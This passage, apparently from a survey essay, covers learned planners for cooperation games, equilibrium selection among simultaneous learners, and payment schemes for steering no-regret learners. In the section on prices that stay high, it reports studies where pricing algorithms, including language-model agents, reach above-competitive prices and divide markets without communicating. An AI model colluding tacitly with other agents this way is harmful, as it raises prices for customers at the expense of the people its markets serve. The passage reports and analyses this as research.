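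For Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues trained new copies on 990 games, used them to train a second planner, and tested this planner and the simple rule in 80 groups each. The second planner produced higher total earnings but distributed them less equally than the simple rule did. Participants clearly preferred the simple rule, which they rated as fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may have contributed to this preference, because they explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the second planner's goal.

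A learned planner cannot decide whether higher total earnings are worth the extra inequality, because researchers choose its objective. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier planner that maximised players' votes in a game where one person could start with more money than the other three. The planner rewarded people for the share of their money they contributed, and withheld returns from those who gave relatively little. People preferred it to a range of rules the researchers wrote. But under majority voting, the three poorer players can always outvote the richer one.

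Yin and colleagues' experiments left open how much reinforcement learning improves on a well-chosen fixed rule. The simple rule partly answers this, because total earnings here were only slightly higher with reinforcement learning. However, the researchers discovered the simple rule by studying a learned planner.

Finding such a policy from scratch can be difficult. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the game to networks of simulated players with overlapping pools. Without guidance, none of eight training runs reached 90 per cent cooperation, and cooperation averaged 5 per cent. Seven of eight runs reached 90 per cent when the planner began by imitating a set of hand-written rules that included Koster and colleagues' simple rule. None did so when the set contained only equal and proportional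 sharing.

Oin and colleagues explain that poor early allocations can push a population into a state of low cooperation that is hard to leave. An unguided planner then rarely encounters the better state, much like the hypothetical bank that never lends to a weak pool. Their planner, trained on games of 200 steps, also became less reliable over longer periods. When it managed unfamiliar networks for 20,000 steps, cooperation eventually declined in two of the four network types. A simpler rule that the researchers derived from the planner kept cooperation high in all four.

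### Recommending who interacts with whom

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, tested a planner with much less power. It could only recommend that players make or break links with one another, and the players could refuse. In each of 15 rounds, 16 players on a network chose to cooperate with all their neighbours or with none. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10.

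The planner trained on simulated players whose chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours they had, how many of those had cooperated, and their own disposition. The researchers fitted these relationships to people's choices in the comparison groups. They then tested the planner on 208 new participants in 13 groups. Cooperation began at an average of 69.5 per cent across all conditions.

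| Planner | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| Never changes the network | 42.8% |
| Recommends random changes | 57.0% |
| Clusters cooperators together | 61.2% |
| Learned | 77.7% |

The learned planner was more conciliatory than clustering, which protects cooperators and punishes defectors by cutting defectors off. The planner almost always recommended links between two cooperators and always recommended breaking links between two defectors. It connected many defectors to cooperators in the early rounds, but later it protected cooperators more. Defectors typically ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators, so they saw mostly cooperation but could take advantage of only a few people.

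Under the learned planner's approach, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators. If people simply copied whoever earned more, as in the replicator model of qualification, cooperation should have fallen. McKee and colleagues suggest that people also care about fairness and tend to conform to others. A planner trained on a population driven only by payoffs might never have discovered this approach.

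As in Koster and colleagues' study, a simple rule performed about as well as the learned planner, in this case a neural network, at supporting cooperation in 14 further groups. The rule used only the players' last choices and the round number. For example, it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last.

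In one follow-up test, McKee and colleagues used a planner that created as many links as possible, to check whether dense networks alone explained their results. The test comes close to a comparison with short-term optimisation because, if players' choices are fixed, connecting every pair of players maximises the group's total payoff for the current round. A link between two cooperators adds 0.10 to that total, a link between a cooperator and a defector adds 0.05, and a link between two defectors adds nothing. Cooperation, on which the payoff depends, fell steeply under this planner. The total payoff may not have fallen straight away, because a denser network produces a higher payoff at any given rate of cooperation.

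### Economies made of artificial people

An earlier project, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), studied learned planners mainly in a simulated economy. It trained a planner to set taxes while simulated workers learned how to respond. The workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses for income. The planner set a rate for each income bracket at the start of each tax year and shared the revenue equally among the workers. Some workers learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another.

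The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly income responds to tax. In a one-step economy, the learned planner found the answer that theory gives as best. *The AI Economist* (2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that in a more complex economy with four workers, learned taxes improved the product of equality and productivity by over 12 per cent compared with the Saez formula. With ten workers the gain was 8.6 per cent. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the four-worker result "suggestive rather than decisive", because it depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the simulation including every important response.

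A test with people gives some reason for this caution. In the first version, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned tax policy improved the trade-off between equality and productivity in simulation by 16 per cent over baselines that included the Saez formula. When people recruited online played the game, the learned policy achieved a trade-off similar to the Saez formula's. It did better on another measure, which gave more weight to people with low incomes.

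Tacchetti and colleagues also point out that the learned tax rates would be hard to adopt. The rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for some people on low incomes. A follow-up on pandemic policy, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes itself as a proof of concept and explicitly does not endorse using its learned policies in the real world.

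*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor built from language models. One hundred artificial workers each had a job, a personality and opinions about tax, with skills drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. They chose how many hours to work, and another language model proposed tax rates based on the results of earlier ones. With seven tax brackets, its final schedule produced 93 per cent more simulated welfare than the US federal schedule. A direct search over nearby schedules improved on the federal schedule by 114 per cent.

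The planner did much worse when it changed taxes before the workers had adjusted. It achieved 62 per cent of the best known welfare with tax years of eight steps, and 90 per cent with tax years of 128 steps. Companies make a similar mistake when they judge a product change after a few days.

The large gain over the US schedule is weak evidence about real taxpayers. The simulation lowered a worker's utility when the worker was dissatisfied with the tax system, and the researchers set this penalty so that one badly matched tax bracket would halve the worker's utility. Much of the gain may have come from removing the penalty. Other simulators can produce even less plausible results. Rawat describes one with 1,000 households in which a learned tax policy produced a four-fold gain in output per head over the Saez formula and a nineteen-fold improvement over the US schedule. Changing tax rates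 could hardly have such large effects in a real economy.

Copies trained on human play are better evidence, because researchers can check their predictions against new groups, as Koster and colleagues did. But these copies may be least reliable where a planner most needs them, in predicting how people would behave at a better equilibrium. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models built by imitation can miss shifts from one equilibrium to another, such as the jump in telephone purchases once enough people have one. Data from before a shift contain no examples of what happens after it, so the planner has to rely on predictions about a state that perhaps nobody has observed.

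Koster and colleagues reduced this problem by testing learned planners on people and using the new data to train better copies. That is practical for a half-hour game but much harder for a tax system. People who know that their behaviour will train the planner may also act strategically to influence it.

### Whether the gains outlast the planner

Both sets of human experiments were short and had low stakes. Participants in Koster and colleagues' experiments played for 15 to 35 minutes, and each unit was worth 0.8 pence, so a player's share of the sustainable earnings from a full pool was about 11 pence a round. Participants in McKee and colleagues' experiments earned an average of $11.79 in about 27 minutes. People may forgive a planner that excludes them from a few rounds of a game more readily than an institution that cuts off their income for several months.

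The groups also started in good condition, with a full pool in one game and 69.5 per cent cooperation in the other. The planners mainly prevented a decline, which is easier than getting a group out of a harmful equilibrium.

Koster and colleagues' Experiment 4 gives some evidence that the learned planner's benefits last while it remains in place. Eighty groups played three games in a row, under either the second learned planner or proportional sharing. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the learned planner and fell under proportional sharing, so the planner's advantage did not depend on players being new to the game. This evidence is limited because the pool was full again at the start of each game.

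Neither team removed the planner to see whether cooperation would continue. In Koster and colleagues' game, researchers could test this by switching to equal sharing halfway through and comparing the results with groups that had shared equally from the start. In McKee and colleagues' game, they could freeze the network. In the comparison groups, most pools emptied under equal sharing and cooperation fell in fixed networks, which suggests that cooperation would be at risk. But people who have experienced sustained cooperation might behave differently.

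Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, did remove the planner, but in a simulation with pairs of artificial learners. The planner paid or fined the learners for 4,000 rounds, and the learners then continued without it for another 4,000. The table gives the probability that both learners cooperated.

| Game | Payoff from cooperating / defecting if the other cooperates | Never a planner | With the planner | After its removal |
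|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 / 2 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Chicken | 3 / 3.5 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 / 4 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, like the invented bank's pool. A player who defects earns 1 if the other also defects, and a player who cooperates alone earns nothing, so cooperating is the better choice only if the other player is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. The learners started with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating, which led towards mutual defection. Temporary payments raised that chance above the threshold, and cooperation then continued without them. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more, so cooperation collapsed when the payments stopped. In chicken, each player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the results after the payments stopped varied widely between runs.

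The payoffs in McKee and colleagues' game resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma, since a player can always save money in the current round by defecting. If payoffs alone determined behaviour, cooperation would need a permanent planner. But participants kept cooperating even though defectors earned at least as much, so payoffs alone do not predict what people would do after the planner left. If people cooperate mainly because most of their neighbours do, a cooperative group might sustain itself, as the stag hunt learners did.

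## Which equilibria many simultaneous learners reach

The planners in those experiments had stopped learning before they met the players, but in many markets all the systems keep learning. Rival shops reprice against one another and banks retrain their models on the same applicants, so each system is part of the others' environment. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems which optimise as if they were alone risk tipping a society into a bad equilibrium. Simple games show when this happens and when it doesn't.

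*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that a learner among others faces a Markov decision process only while the others keep their policies fixed. Once they learn too, the same action in the same state can have a different result a month later, and old records describe rivals that have since changed. A single learner in a fixed environment has a best policy, but in a game each learner's best policy depends on everyone else's, and there may be several combinations of policies from which no learner gains by changing only its own.

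### A stag hunt between two learners

The stag hunt appeared earlier in a version where cooperation needed a partner who cooperated more than half the time. The payoffs here are less forgiving:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 3 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 4q on average and defecting earns 3, so cooperating is better only when q is above 75 per cent.

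If both learners start by cooperating 70 per cent of the time, each gets an average payoff of 2.86. If one then cuts its cooperation to 60 per cent, its own payoff rises by 0.02 and the other's falls by 0.28. Both have the same reason to cut, but if both do, each gets 2.64. Each learner correctly calculated that the cut would raise its payoff against the other's old policy, but the other changed its policy at the same time.

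The table follows two such pairs, using the replicator equation that described imitation among borrowers.

| Round | Cooperation from 70% | Payoff | Cooperation from 80% | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 2.86 | 80% | 3.16 |
| 3 | 64% | 2.72 | 83% | 3.28 |
| 6 | 47% | 2.47 | 88% | 3.46 |
| 9 | 7% | 2.82 | 93% | 3.65 |
| Long run | 0% | 3.00 | 100% | 4.00 |

Both columns use the same learning rule. The pair that started lower finishes with slightly more than it began with, so neither learner's record would show that it had missed a payoff of 4.

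When the learners start from different points, the equilibrium they reach also depends on how fast each one adapts. Suppose that one cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the other 65 per cent, and that each adjusts in proportion to what it would gain. A learner gains from cooperating more only if its partner cooperates more than 75 per cent of the time, so the first learner starts to cooperate less and the second starts to cooperate more. If they adapt equally fast, the second rises above 75 per cent before the first falls below it, and both go on to full cooperation. If the first adapts four times as fast as the second, it falls below 75 per cent before the second rises above it, and both end up defecting.

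Random exploration does not solve this. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a game like this is the equilibrium whose action earns more against a partner who picks at random. Defecting earns 3 against such a partner and cooperating earns 2, so mutual defection is risk-dominant. Rare mistakes therefore end mutual cooperation far more often than mutual defection. In a large population, just over a quarter of the learners experimenting with defection at once would end cooperation, whereas more than three-quarters would have to experiment with cooperation to end defection.

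A patient learner could do better with a single partner. If it cooperated for five rounds while the partner still defected, it would earn nothing in those rounds and 4 in each round after the partner had adapted. By the earlier break-even condition, this is worthwhile when γ⁵ exceeds 3/4, or γ exceeds about 0.944, a horizon of 18 rounds. Yin and colleagues had this kind of sacrifice in mind. Among a hundred learners who meet at random, however, one persistent cooperator barely changes what the others experience. Whatever its discount factor, it would lose 3 a round for as long as it kept trying. A longer horizon therefore does not help unless the learners can coordinate or a planner pays enough of them to switch.

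### What no-regret learning guarantees

No-regret learning, which made mixtures of retrained models approximately stable, offers a similar guarantee in games. If every player learns this way, the record of their joint play approaches the set of **coarse correlated equilibria**. These are distributions over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. In symbols, for every player p and every action j,

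E[uₚ(j, a₋ₚ)] ≤ E[uₚ(a)],

where a is a joint action drawn from the distribution, a₋ₚ is the other players' part of it and u is the payoff. The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of regret. If the distribution is simply the record of the first T rounds, the most that a player could gain by committing to one action is that player's regret divided by T.

The no-regret guarantee does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the stag hunt, suppose both players cooperate on a share m of days and both defect on the rest. Each averages 3 + m. Always cooperating would have averaged 4m and always defecting 3, so neither player has any regret, whatever m is. No-regret learning ensures only an average of at least 3 here, which is the payoff at the worse equilibrium. The guarantee also applies only to averages over time, so play can keep changing from day to day.

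Barman and Ligett (2015) prove in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that, in games with a succinct description, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can do this in every such game. A succinct description is a short rule that gives everyone's payoffs even though the number of joint actions is enormous. For example, thirty drivers who each choose between two roads have over a billion joint choices, but a formula for the delay on each road gives the payoffs for all of them.

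Their proof starts from a game with n players in which it is already NP-hard to tell whether any joint action reaches some target total. It then changes the payoffs and lets every player quit:

- If nobody quits, the players share the total equally.
- If exactly one player quits, that player gets 1/n of the target and the others get nothing.
- If several quit, each of them gets a small payoff and the others get nothing.

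The worst equilibrium is the one where everybody quits, which is stable because a player who came back alone would get nothing. A better equilibrium exists only if the best joint action reaches the target. In that case the joint action is itself an equilibrium, since nobody gains by quitting, but if it falls short, quitting is too attractive for any better equilibrium to exist. A method that could find a better equilibrium would therefore also solve the original hard problem. With 100 players and a target of 100, each player gets at least 1 in the better equilibrium and may get as little as 0.01 when everybody quits.

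The theorem also covers approximate equilibria and potential games, a class that includes traffic congestion and is usually easy to analyse. But it is a result about the hardest cases, so it does not imply that learners usually end up in the worst equilibrium. It also does not explain the stag hunt, where the better equilibrium is obvious from the payoff table. The learners fail to reach it because neither gains by changing strategy alone.

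Barman and Ligett also found an exception in aggregative games, where each player's payoff depends only on that player's own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as total output in a market. They give an efficient algorithm for these games that comes close to the best correlated equilibrium. A mediator who knows all the payoffs could use it to recommend an action privately to each player, but independent learners would not necessarily find the same equilibrium.

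### Games that limit the damage

Some games protect welfare even when nobody coordinates. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, build on a condition called smoothness, which Tim Roughgarden introduced. Let OPT be the highest possible total payoff, x\* a joint action that achieves it, and W(x) the total at any other joint action x. A game is smooth, with constants λ and μ, if for every x

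Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ\*, x₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·W(x).

The left side adds up what each player would get by switching alone to its part of the best joint action. A no-regret player does at least as well on average as it would have by making that switch. The average total W must therefore be at least λ·OPT − μ·W, which rearranges to

W ≥ [λ/(1 + μ)]·OPT.

With λ = μ = 1, for example, no-regret learners achieve at least half of the best total. Such bounds on the price of anarchy apply to road networks where delays rise linearly with traffic, and to submodular utility games, where contributions have diminishing returns. The games in Barman and Ligett's proof cannot have a useful bound of this kind, because their worst equilibrium may achieve only 1/n of the best total.

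A bound limits the loss but doesn't rule out a harmful equilibrium. The stag hunt is smooth with λ = 1 and μ = 4/3, so any equilibrium achieves at least 43 per cent of the best total payoff. Mutual defection is an equilibrium that achieves 75 per cent, yet both players do worse than if they cooperated.

Anagnostides and Sandholm show that the bound can approach 100 per cent in some games with very many players, often because each player's influence on the others becomes negligible. If the bound approaches 100 per cent fast enough, certain no-regret methods also lead to an approximate equilibrium, in which almost all players are close to their best responses. More traditional learning rules can fail to approach such an equilibrium even when every equilibrium is fully efficient.

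These guarantees cover only the players' own payoffs. If the players are sellers, a high total may simply mean high prices.

### Too many predictors, or too much haste

Learners can fail to reach an equilibrium even when it is the only one and a good one. In Piliouras and Yu's *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022), several predictors forecast the same outcome, much as hedge funds forecast a price that their own trades then move. Each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, and predictors with more influence push it harder. L is the sum of their influences. The system has a single stable point, which is also optimal.

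Each predictor divides its weight between two features, putting p on one and 1 − p on the other. After each round it shifts the weights to reduce its current error, at a learning rate η. In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, where all the predictors start alike, the rule is

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] − k(p − 0.7), with k = 20η(1 + L).

The stable point is p = 0.7. With L = 14 and a start at 0.2, two learning rates give these results:

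| Round | η = 0.02 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The slower predictors settle almost at once. The faster ones overshoot, and Piliouras and Yu's simulation shows that their path is chaotic. The path never settles, and small differences in its starting point grow until it becomes impossible to predict. The prediction errors are also chaotic.

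The stable point can hold only if k is below about 9.5. At η = 0.05, k equals 1 + L, so at most eight predictors with an influence of 1 each can settle. A firm that has updated its model safely for years could become part of an unstable system because a competitor entered the market. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed learning rate, chaos follows once total influence is large enough. A single very influential predictor can also cause chaos, so the number of learners matters only because each one adds to the total.

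Speed can also change which of two stable states a system reaches. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models a population of banks that choose between a moderate and a strict cut-off. Applicants who would repay can pay to improve their applications further. Those who would default can pay a little to fake their information or more to genuinely improve. Only strict banks can detect faking, but they also reject applicants who would repay but have not made the extra improvement.

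Two states are stable when enough applicants are good, and unqualified applicants fake in both. With 85 per cent good applicants and the model's other settings, the average payoffs are as follows:

| | Moderate banks | Strict banks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9.5 | 17 |
| Good applicant | 50 | 45 |
| Unqualified applicant | 49 | −1 |

Faster retraining made banks more likely to reach the moderate state, which is worse for them. The share of starting points that led there rose from 30 per cent when banks adapted at the same rate as applicants to 52 per cent when they adapted five times as fast.

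In the model, if applicants start evenly split between their options, a moderate bank earns 14.75 per applicant and a strict one 8.5, because strict banks turn away many good applicants. Banks that adapt quickly therefore become moderate before the good applicants have adapted. Once fewer than a tenth of banks are strict, good applicants no longer benefit from extra improvement and stop making it. If banks adapt slowly, good applicants adapt first, and strictness then earns more because it keeps out the fakers.

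This basin is harmful only for the banks. Every applicant does better there, and the total per bank and applicant is also higher, at 59.35 compared with 55.1. However, the model leaves out any harm to borrowers from default, and including it could reverse the comparison. Couto and colleagues also note that Zrnic and colleagues (2021) found lower risk for both sides when a single decision-maker updated faster, so the effect of speed may depend on having many institutions. Better detection had a clearer benefit. When moderate banks could recognise faking, 96 per cent of starting points led to a state in which good applicants faced no extra burden and unqualified ones genuinely improved.

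### Prices that stay high

Pricing algorithms can raise one another's profits at their customers' expense. In several simulations, beginning with those of Calvano and colleagues (2020), independent reinforcement learners arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that this can happen even if the algorithms are myopic and never punish a rival for cutting its price.

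Consider two sellers who each earn 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. A seller who undercuts a high-priced rival earns 4 and leaves the rival with nothing. Each algorithm keeps an estimate of what each price earns, usually picks the price with the higher estimate, and occasionally experiments. The estimates then go through a cycle:

1. While both prices are high, each algorithm estimates a high price at about 3.
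2. Experiments with a low price earn 4, so one algorithm switches to it.
3. The rival soon switches too. Both now earn 1, and their estimates for the low price fall.
4. They have seldom tried the high price in the meantime, so its estimate is still near 3, and both return to it.

The algorithms experiment independently, but their estimates become linked because each one's earnings depend on the prices both choose. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". It disappears when an algorithm updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, for instance by also working out what the price it didn't choose would have earned.

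No-regret learning would prevent these high prices as well. In this market, a low price earns 1 more than a high one whatever the rival does, so a learner that kept charging the high price would build up regret. The no-regret property did not help the stag hunt players reach the better equilibrium, but here it protects customers by preventing an arrangement that is better for the sellers.

Patient sellers can also keep prices high if each would answer any undercutting with low prices for ever. Keeping the price high is then at least as profitable as undercutting if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ), which holds when γ is at least one-third. A long horizon can help a learner escape a bad equilibrium, but here it helps sellers maintain one that is bad for everybody else. The model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that collusion is harder to sustain when one seller is less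 patient than the other, because the impatient seller gains more from undercutting.

Language models can also reach such outcomes. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on whether language-model pricing agents collude without being told to. Trivedi and colleagues report that these agents converged on prices above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (2026) discusses a different form of collusion, in which simulated firms run by language models sold several products and divided the markets among themselves without communicating directly.

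*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is good evidence that the interaction between the two stations' software matters, because if the software had raised margins just by forecasting demand better, a lone adopter should have benefited too. The study doesn't show how the interaction raised margins. Most studies of algorithmic collusion also involve only two sellers, and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder to sustain when there are more.

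Learners can fall short of the best outcome even when their interests agree. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a learning algorithm that advises a person who understands its current policy. When the two share interests, every stable outcome in the paper's baseline captures at least 98 per cent of the possible benefit, but the algorithm's experiments can keep them from achieving all of it. The person knows that any message might be an experiment, so they respond cautiously, and the algorithm exaggerates to compensate.

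If the advising algorithm prefers higher actions than the person does, its advice never settles into an equilibrium. In simulations, the algorithm kept inflating its messages and the person kept adjusting, yet both did better than in the best equilibrium that standard theory allows.

### Agents that serve different users

Language-model agents increasingly act for people who share a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinating agent that served every user with separate agents, one per user, that could message one another. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value, and the third shows how often an urgent patient was booked in time and the displaced patient rebooked.

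| Task | Coordinator, Opus / Sonnet | Separate agents, Opus / Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In a fourth task, assistants arranged group meals and trips for which one user had made a particular request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

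The failures differed between tasks. In the budget task, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it committed. More communication did not always help, as Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without messaging (81 per cent) than with it (69.5 per cent) in the episodes that both completed.

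These results are weak evidence of a harmful equilibrium, although they fit the stag hunt's lesson that actions that are sensible for each user can produce a poor result for the group. The agents did not retrain on the outcomes, and the researchers did not test whether any agent could have gained by acting differently. Simple instructions also removed much of the problem. When the clinic agents were told to book urgent patients that day and to act on information from any caller, success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator in both cases. Unclear responsibilities seem to explain more of the shortfall than conflicting interests do.

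Identical agents can also fail because they all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The agents chose the most popular option about equally often under both kinds of number, but those choices were distributed differently within each group. The different numbers worked rather like a mediator's recommendations, because they gave otherwise identical agents a way to act differently. They did not help a model called Haiku, which chose the same option in every condition.

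### Does optimising alone select bad equilibria?

Trivedi and colleagues generalise from cases like these. Developers usually train and test an AI system as if the world would not respond to it, but people, institutions and other algorithms adapt after deployment. The system's performance then differs from its test results, and society may move into another basin of attraction. They call this second danger equilibrium-selection risk and measure it as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one.

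Their formal result concerns the first danger. It splits the effect of a small step of optimisation into two parts:

change in deployed performance = direct gain + effect of others' responses

Trivedi and colleagues assume that the direct gain is positive, that others' best responses change smoothly, and that these responses harm the system. If the responses are large enough, their harm exceeds the direct gain, and optimising for the test makes the deployed system worse. For example, if a step would gain 2 with no response and each unit of response subtracts 3, a one-unit response produces a net loss of 1, while a half-unit response leaves a net gain of 0.5.

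The mathematics is sound for responses like these, but the proof requires the others to move both far and in a harmful direction, and the stated conditions guarantee only that they move far. In many of the systems described earlier, people's responses help the operator, as when lending makes borrowers more creditworthy. The result therefore shows one way optimisation can defeat itself, but not how common this is.

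It also does not establish which equilibrium a society reaches. Sellers with high prices have no reason to stop, unlike an operator whose own results deteriorate. Trivedi and colleagues define equilibrium selection and give examples but prove no theorem about it, and the stag hunt shows why a general theorem is unlikely. In that game, learners that optimise alone reach the bad equilibrium if they start at 70 per cent cooperation and the good one if they start at 80 per cent. The smoothness bounds rule out very bad outcomes in whole classes of games.

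Some of the evidence they cite is weaker than they suggest. They claim that recommenders have measurably increased polarisation, citing in part Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, but that audit measured immediate reactions to a single set of posts. The pricing studies support their argument better because the harm in those studies clearly comes from the interaction between learners.

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that a group of interacting systems may fail in more ways than one well-designed system. *Worse Together* gives this objection some support, since a single coordinator usually beat a team without special instructions. Trivedi and colleagues reply that any single system still has to operate among people, institutions and other algorithms, so designing it as if it were alone only postpones the problem. This is a fair answer for a company entering a competitive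 market, but it is less convincing for a clinic that can let one agent manage its whole calendar.

Trivedi and colleagues answer the objection that a system could simply learn to predict how others will adapt. They argue that large deployments create situations with no precedent, that people respond to the predictions themselves, and that there are too many possible combinations to model. The planners trained on copies of human players show that prediction can work in a small, repeatable game. Outside such games, far-sighted learners face this difficulty as much as myopic ones, because they too must predict behaviour at an equilibrium they have not yet reached.

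## Steering other learners with payments, information and advice

Two learners that start at 70 per cent cooperation in the stag hunt drift to the worse equilibrium, but a planner could move them to the better one with a temporary subsidy. This is an example of steering, which means influencing agents while they learn so that they settle on a chosen outcome. In that game, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 4q on average when a share q of the population cooperates, so cooperating becomes the better choice with a bonus of more than 3 − 4q. At 50 per cent cooperation, the bonus must be more than 1. The necessary bonus shrinks as cooperation spreads, and the planner can stop paying once cooperation passes 75 per cent.

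Suppose a large population starts at 50 per cent and learns by the replicator equation, as before. The table compares four offers.

| Offer to each cooperator | Rounds until cooperation passes 75% | Total paid per member of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1.1 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Bonus of 1.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Bonus of 3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 4, but only if the partner defects | 4 | 3.7 |

The smallest bonus costs the most, because the learners respond to it slowly and the planner has to keep paying. Stopping early is worse, because a planner that withdrew the bonus of 1.5 after four rounds would have spent 3.4 per person and cooperation would still fall back from 71 per cent. To choose well, the planner has to know the payoffs, the current share of cooperators and how fast the learners adapt.

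### A guarantee that is rarely called on

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less about the learners. Players may behave in any way, provided that their average regret shrinks towards zero. The planner must ensure that, as the number of rounds T grows, the average payment per round approaches zero and play approaches a target equilibrium.

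Their solution for games with simultaneous moves resembles the last row of the table. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the planner pays each player as follows:

- 1 + α if the player follows the target and somebody else does not
- α if everybody follows the target
- nothing if the player does not follow it

If another player deviates from the target, a player who follows it gets at least 1 + α, more than any other action could give. If everyone else follows the target, following it is already a best choice because the target is an equilibrium, and α breaks any tie. Following the target is therefore better by at least α whatever the others do. The planner needs to know the target and the highest possible payoff, but not the learning rule.

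A player loses at least α each time it strays from the target, so a player with an average regret of ρ can stray in at most about a fraction ρ/α of the rounds. A larger α therefore keeps players on target more often, but the planner pays it in every round. The best compromise is an α proportional to the square root of the average regret. For common learning methods, whose total regret grows like √T, both the payments and the distance from the target then shrink like T^(−1/4).

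This convergence is slow. With two players and a total regret of at most √T, the theorem guarantees that after a million rounds at most 9 per cent of play was off target and the average payment was at most 0.18. After a hundred million rounds, these bounds fall to 3 per cent and 0.06. The total paid keeps growing even as the average payment approaches zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a planner cannot avoid this by fixing a total budget B in advance. In their example, the players are at the worse of a game's two equilibria, and the planner must offer somebody more than ½ to move them. The players can accept the money for a round and then go back, which uses up the budget after at most 2B such rounds. Their regret stays within the allowed limit, and they play the worse equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds.

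The subsidy in the stag hunt needed only a fixed total because learners who imitate success keep cooperating once cooperation passes 75 per cent. The no-regret assumption also covers players who stop cooperating whenever the payments stop. A planner has to keep offering payments indefinitely unless it can rule out such players.

### What the planner can see

In many games, players move in turn and do not know everything that has happened. Payments with a fixed upper limit per round still work in these games if the planner sees each player's whole plan, including what the player would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit is enough for all games if the planner sees only the moves that players made.

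Their proof uses a stag hunt with n hunters, each of whom chooses between stag and hare without knowing which of two situations applies. Usually one hunter is alone, and gets ½ for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. Occasionally, with probability 1/(n + 1), all of them hunt together in turn from a random starting point, and each gets 1 if everybody chooses stag. Suppose that everybody currently chooses hare. The planner has two ways to reward a switch to stag:

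- It can pay lone hunters who choose stag. But lone hunts remain common at the target equilibrium, so these payments would never fade.
- It can pay a hunter who goes first in a joint hunt and chooses stag just before the next one chooses hare. This would not happen at the target, but at present it is n times rarer than being alone, so the payment has to exceed n/2.

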